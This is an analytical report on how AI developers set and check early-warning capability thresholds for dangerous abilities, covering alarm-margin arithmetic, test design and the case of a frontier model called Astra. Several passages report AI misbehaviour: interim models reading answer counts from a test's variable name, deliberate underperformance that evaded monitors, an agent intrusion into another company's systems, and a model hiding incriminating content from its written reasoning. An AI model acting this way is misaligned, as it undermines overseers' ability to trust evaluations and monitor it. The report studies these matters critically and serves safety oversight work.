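Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that newer models give better advice suggests that the threshold will be crossed gradually, but nobody has yet shown that novices can act on that advice. A more realistic test might also be a better indicator. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that older benchmarks built around charts and images selected for publication may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. That is plausible, but somebody will have to check scores on the new tasks against laboratory results too.

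The evidence for a slow crossing is stronger in software, because several studies cover more than one point in time. METR's original developers were slower with AI at first and were probably faster later. At the company with the productivity target, the effect of adopting AI grew from about 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine months. On GitHub, the first generation of tools raised releases by 10% and the second by 20%.

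None of these comparisons shows that better models caused the improvement. METR's sample changed along with the tools. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of practice, and found that a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real release dates. The developers may have improved mainly because they were learning to use AI. That kind of gain depends on how long people have had the tools, which no benchmark measures.

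## How AI developers use early indicators in safety decisions

An AI company that plans to add safeguards once its models become dangerous has to forecast when that will be. Most large developers have published frameworks that explain how they intend to do this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies, most of which describe dangerous levels of ability and check test results against them.

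OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

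### Where to put the alarm

Safeguards take time to build, so developers need warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore pairs each "critical capability level" with an earlier alert threshold, which the company checks for using "early warning evaluations". A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so staff estimate how close it is and draw up a response plan.

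How much earlier the alarm has to be depends on three lengths of time. Suppose a company tests every three months, needs four months to build safeguards, and sees the measured ability double every four months. In the worst case, the ability passes the alarm level the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes its safeguards four months after that. In those seven months the ability grows by a factor of

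$$2^{7/4} \approx 3.4,$$

so the alarm must sit at about 1/3.4 of the threshold, or 30%. In general, if $L$ is the threshold, $I$ the interval between tests, $S$ the time needed for safeguards and $D$ the doubling time, the alarm level is

$$A = L \cdot 2^{-(I+S)/D}.$$

| Change to the example | Alarm level, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Tests every month | 42% |
| Ability doubles every eight months | 55% |
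| Safeguards ready in advance | 59% |
| Ability doubles every two months | 9% |
| Tests bring out only half of the model's ability | 15% |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps more than testing three times as often. The last row matters because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better tools or prompts.

Google DeepMind describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. In defining them, it mentions the time until the next assessment but not the time needed to build safeguards. With the numbers above, that would put the alarm at 59%, which is early enough only if the safeguards already exist. The company applies some safeguards in advance, but says it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the critical level. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, it said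 that if an alarm came before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

An early alarm also risks being false. In the example, the alarm goes off four to seven months before the crossing, but it is false if progress stalls anywhere between 30% and 100% of the threshold. Google DeepMind allows itself to move the alert threshold after an alarm if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is a sensible response to a false alarm, but outsiders can't count false alarms unless the company publishes the original alert threshold.

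The formula works only with a measure that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so wide that it could contain both an alarm level and a threshold 3.4 times higher.

The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly and that tests follow a calendar. But companies test when they have a new model, and a model 3.4 times as capable as its predecessor can go from just below the alarm to the threshold in one step. Google DeepMind does its full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. OpenAI also tests before deployment, but can test an earlier version if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. If a company uses a model internally for months before release, the real interval between tests may be longer than it looks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model now needs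 a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Ruling a capability out and confirming it

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance, called an indicative threshold. If a model stays below these scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model scores above them, the group can declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as an expert assessment or a laboratory study.

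The two stages, ruling out a dangerous ability and confirming it, need different kinds of test. To rule the ability out, a company wants an easy test that nearly every model with the ability would pass, so that failing is strong evidence that a model lacks it. The test used to confirm the ability should be one that a harmless model would almost never pass.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
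| Dangerous models that pass | 98 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless models that pass | 450 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | 18% | 82% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 0.4% | 6% |

A company that used the easy test to confirm danger would be wrong four times out of five. If it used the hard test to rule out danger, it would clear 60 of the 100 dangerous models.

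An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used the same logic. Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise it had to strengthen them, even if it hadn't confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, and run a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need even more protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48% on a set of biology troubleshooting questions, above OpenAI's indicative threshold for High of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. The 2025 trial showed that a score like this can't confirm that a model helps novices in a laboratory. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four prediction tasks with unpublished data or a specialist company's measurements, and Astra scored below the indicative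 level on all of them.

| Task | Indicative level for Critical | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus shell assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in bacteria-infecting viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

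On the virus-shell task, Astra did no better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that poor results on the human protein task may indicate limited Critical ability, because that task is more constrained than designing something new. But it calls its alarm levels preliminary and says most were difficult to set. For three of the tasks, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so those levels depend in part on expert forecasts of where danger begins.

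A low score rules out an ability only if the model did its best and the test worked properly. On an older protein-binding test that OpenAI has retired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero. Some interim versions of the model had also inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test's software. In separate adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. Those findings came largely from cases where OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so they are not evidence that Astra held back in biology, but they do weaken any conclusion that depends on a low score.

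### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model with its system card. OpenAI's agents carried out their July intrusion into another company's systems about five months after the first High designation and a few weeks before the first warning about Critical.

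The August warning came 25 days before the Critical designation, but those 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to reach a conclusion, not how far the warning preceded the crossing. Both statements were about Astra, which may well have already had the ability on 7 August. If so, the lead time was zero. The February designation was a better early warning for Critical because it came six months before the August warning.

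OpenAI had not finished its written preparations when the warning came. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, noted at the time that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished version by the end of November.

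In the meantime, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, delayed parts of the release and strengthened the safeguards. A pause can replace some of the safety margin. If a company stops improving and using a model when the alarm is triggered, the model's ability doesn't grow while staff build the safeguards, so the margin only has to cover the interval between tests. But a pause costs money and gives rivals time to catch up, so it is less dependable than an early alarm.

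To be Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it any ideas of their own. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Breaking into the official release took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

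Results from an outside company, Irregular, are harder to interpret. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results can be right, because the targets and test conditions differed. OpenAI's designation is defensible, and caution was reasonable given the stakes. But two experts with the same evidence could disagree about whether Astra had broken into "many hardened" systems, so the date of the crossing depends partly on how the threshold is worded.

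### Alarms that nobody can score

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is as hard to score as a forecast as it was when CIA analysts used it about a Chinese nuclear test in 1964. Unlike the analysts, OpenAI changed what it was doing because of that assessment.

Astra is unusual because a firm conclusion followed. The February designation was a precaution, and a company that has already applied the safeguards has little reason to spend money testing whether they were necessary. The safeguards also make this harder to judge, because if nobody uses a High model to cause a disaster, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked.

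If companies make ten precautionary designations, later confirm four, withdraw one and never settle the other five, the share of false alarms is between 10% and 60%. Even that range relies on the companies' own verdicts. Missed crossings are even harder to count, because a company that wrongly declares a model safe has no reason to keep testing it.

Companies could make the accuracy of these designations easier to check by stating a probability with each one. They could also retest old models a year later with better tools. If a model designated High in February still failed the tests for that level, that would suggest a false alarm, though outsiders might still find capabilities that the testers missed.

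### When AI does the research

Companies have tended to define thresholds for AI research by results. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into one level for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a dramatic acceleration in progress (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, which the company calls a leading indicator. The alternative is a lagging indicator, a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

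A lagging indicator is easier to verify but gives no warning. If "several months" means three, a company progressing five times as fast as in 2024 would have made 15 months' worth of progress by the time it met the definition. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has the same weakness, since a model reaches the threshold only after people have used the model to speed up AI development substantially.

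Google DeepMind has a good reason for treating its own experience of using AI for AI research as evidence, along with test results. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at this than it does, whereas outsiders may try much harder than the company to bring out a model's abilities in weapons or hacking.

Anthropic has published indicators of this kind. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Despite these increases, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

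These numbers are compatible. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and that work then takes no time at all, the remaining work sets the speed, and progress is faster by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If AI removes 26% of the work, the pace of research rises by a factor of 1.35. If writing code takes up 30% of researchers' time and Claude does 80% of it, AI removes 24% of the work and the factor is 1.32. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the work. This calculation is only a guide, because it leaves out the time people spend checking what AI produces and the extra experiments AI can run that nobody would have had time for.

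The 26% is also a poor basis for a forecast. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 90% towards the end of 2027. A line on the log-odds scale, which suits shares better because they can't exceed 100%, reaches 90% around the start of February 2027. We also don't know how consistent the ratings are, because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

The finding about the pace is also uncertain. METR's interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's capabilities index includes a doubling, so a company that had set its threshold at a doubling could not tell whether it had crossed that threshold.

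In September 2026, Ramez Naam, who is sceptical that AI research is taking off, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI, however, reports a meaningful gain on one such test of 41 problems from its own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78% of them, which was still below OpenAI's indicative level for High. High corresponds to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

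OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because it involves searching through a lot of information but doesn't require new infrastructure. Whether it is a reliable sign depends on how much of a research project consists of finding bugs. If choosing what to study is the slowest part, debugging scores could reach 100% while research hardly speeds up.

### Worn-out tests and staff judgement

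The margin calculation depends on a growth rate, which companies can't carry over when they have to replace their tests. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for High cyber capability because models were getting close to the maximum score. On one of the replacements, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects this score is too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled.

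OpenAI then built a version of the test using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. The new test is better evidence of what Astra can do, but because only a few models have scores, it provides little evidence of how fast the ability is growing.

Problems like these are the companies' main argument for relying on judgement. OpenAI says its decisions reflect all the available evidence, including how sound each test is, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. The argument has merit, since developers following a fixed rule would have had to accept the ExploitBench score as it stood. But the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations,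 the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. OpenAI uses outside testers when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Irregular's results show why outside testing is useful, because without them readers of the system card would have seen only the successful attacks on hardened targets.

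Companies also change the thresholds themselves. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they had played no practical part in its work. The company may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, so its warnings now come earlier.

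Anthropic changed its policy the most. Its first policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to required safeguards. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table of thresholds among its recommendations for the whole industry. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had become less certain about how to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research institute, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. That is fair, but the change also leaves outsiders with fewer firm predictions to check.

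OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss. A growth rate would be easier to estimate from perplexity than from a series of short-lived tests, but developers would still have to work out which perplexity value corresponds to a dangerous ability.

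OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from letting models reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

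OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. Its own results on this are getting worse, because Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it.
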